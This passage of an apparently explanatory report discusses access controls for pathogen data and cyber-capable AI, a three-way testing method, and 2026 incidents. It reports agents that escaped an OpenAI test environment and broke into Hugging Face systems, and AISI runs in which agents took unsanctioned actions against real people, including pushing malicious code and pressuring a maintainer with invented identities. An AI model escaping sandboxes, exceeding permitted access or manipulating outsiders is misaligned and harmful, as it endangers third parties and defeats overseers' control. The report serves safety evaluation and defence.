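Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that secure systems with enough computing power are expensive, so they want public money for a shared platform. They also note that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and that scientists have little chance of appeal. Their proposal therefore includes guaranteed deadlines, an independent appeal, and rules specific enough to leave little room for local judgement.

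Some evidence suggests that the data matter. The protein model ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks after its developers left viral proteins out of its training. But the levels are based on the assumption that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence alone, and some models predict viral fitness from sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels would need revision if this works well enough in general.

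The levels also concern data for training biological models. A paper could still describe a result in prose that an agent can read, even if the measurements behind it were at level 3.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim that the researchers endorsed data controls.

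The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies graded access to the tools instead of the data. It sets out risk levels for tools, criteria for legitimate users and ways to verify them. Such a scheme can't restrict the many tools that are already open-source. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

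*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends structured access to highly capable cyber models and secure access for defenders. It names Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak among efforts to repair software with AI.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) already has a form of trusted access. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI can test models with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. Vetting for this kind of access covers the people who use the model, but not what an agent then does by itself.

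### The dispute over publication

People who favour openness argue that defenders are the main readers of attack documentation. A company can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, and other researchers can't check a result without the data. Supporters of controls accept much of this. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and keeping access open in almost all other fields.

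Restricting data can also delay the response to an outbreak. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the data levels would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That might still be late, because researchers need the data most in the first weeks, when nobody knows how serious the outbreak will be.

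Defenders of openness also point out that copies are already online, so a restriction burdens people who follow the rules while an attacker can still download a copy. Bloomfield and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting only newly created data.

The argument for restricting what agents read is that they can use it quickly and widely. At the speed and cost of the kernel tests, three agents running around the clock could try all of a day's new CVE entries for about $500. The real pace would probably be slower because many entries come without a public patch, but no human team reads nearly that fast.

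Supporters of restriction also argue that data are one of the few things left to control. Bloomfield and colleagues write that computing power and programming help are widely available, but producing biological data takes money and expertise.

Restricting access makes more sense for new pathogen data than for vulnerability records. A software patch has to reach its users, and an agent can often work out the flaw from it, whereas nobody can work out a laboratory measurement from something that has to stay public. Restriction makes least sense for capture-the-flag write-ups, which students rely on and which barely helped CRAKEN.

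### Testing the same tasks three ways

Testers can measure what documents add to a dangerous capability by giving a model the same tasks without documents, with a fixed collection of documents, and with live search. Everything else should stay the same, including the instructions, the other tools, and the limits on time and tokens. To assess data filtering, they also need an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The success rates below are invented.

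| Model | Closed-book, % | Fixed collection, % | Live search, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Trained on filtered data | 10 | 35 | 50 |

In this example, filtering lowers the success rate by 30 points in the closed-book test, 15 with the collection and 10 with live search. A developer who reported only the closed-book result would greatly overstate the protection.

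With a fixed collection, testers can repeat the run exactly, remove published solutions to the tasks, and check whether the remaining documents contain the answers. Another run with unrelated documents of the same length would show how much the added length alone affects the agent's performance. But because the testers choose the documents, they may leave out something that a persistent agent would find.

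Live search avoids that weakness, but the pages change between runs and may include the answers. Testers should check which pages the agent opened. If it solved 60 of 100 tasks and had found published solutions to 12 of those 60, the report should list those 12 separately from the other 48. A copied solution still matters, because an attacker could copy it too, but it is poor evidence that the agent could attack a new target.

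ExploitGym tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the public version checks whether the agent used the intended flaw, while OpenAI's internal version checked only the answer. The internal version would therefore have counted a solution found online as a success.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with reduced safeguards to measure its models' full ability. OpenAI did not intend to give the agents internet access, but they got out of their test environment, searched for solutions online, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver of the incident. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

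Hard tasks played a large part. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may be impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. A test should let agents report that a task looks impossible, and the grader should reward correct reports.

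Staff also missed a chance to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

OpenAI had switched off protections that its customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. Its production safeguards would also have flagged the agents' ExploitGym outputs as unsafe. OpenAI ran these tests itself and already knew what to look for, so the results may overstate how well the protections would handle a different incident.

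### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI, unlike OpenAI, had deliberately allowed internet access. It ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models, with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. On July 28, 2026, its monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. They later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, aimed at real people and organisations.

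Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they are not independent events. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

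AISI gives several reasons for this behavior: the task was hard, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that it had no permitted solution, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

### Reading without acting

AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. A stored set of those tools might have been enough, and the agents would have had nobody to contact. Testers who want to know what documents add can likewise usually rely on a stored copy of the web. It contains the same manuals, papers and vulnerability records as the live pages, but an agent reading it can't open an account, write to a stranger or change someone's code.

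After the incident, OpenAI limited its high-risk research workloads to a cached web service and allowed live fetching for other workloads only case by case. AISI now requires testers to justify live access and is building monitoring that can block an action during a run.

A cache protects outsiders only if it serves stored copies without connecting to live sites. In May 2026, agents in another OpenAI workload created a repository on Hugging Face through an earlier web cache that did connect to live sites. The test environment also has to be secure, since withholding permission to use the internet didn't stop OpenAI's agents from reaching it in July.

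Stored copies of web pages go out of date, and their search boxes and login pages don't work. Testers also have to collect the pages before they know what the agent will look for. An agent in everyday use may need live information, but it can have permission to read without permission to act. For example, an agent that helps a company decide which patches to install needs the new CVE entries every day, but it doesn't need to send anything to other people's servers.
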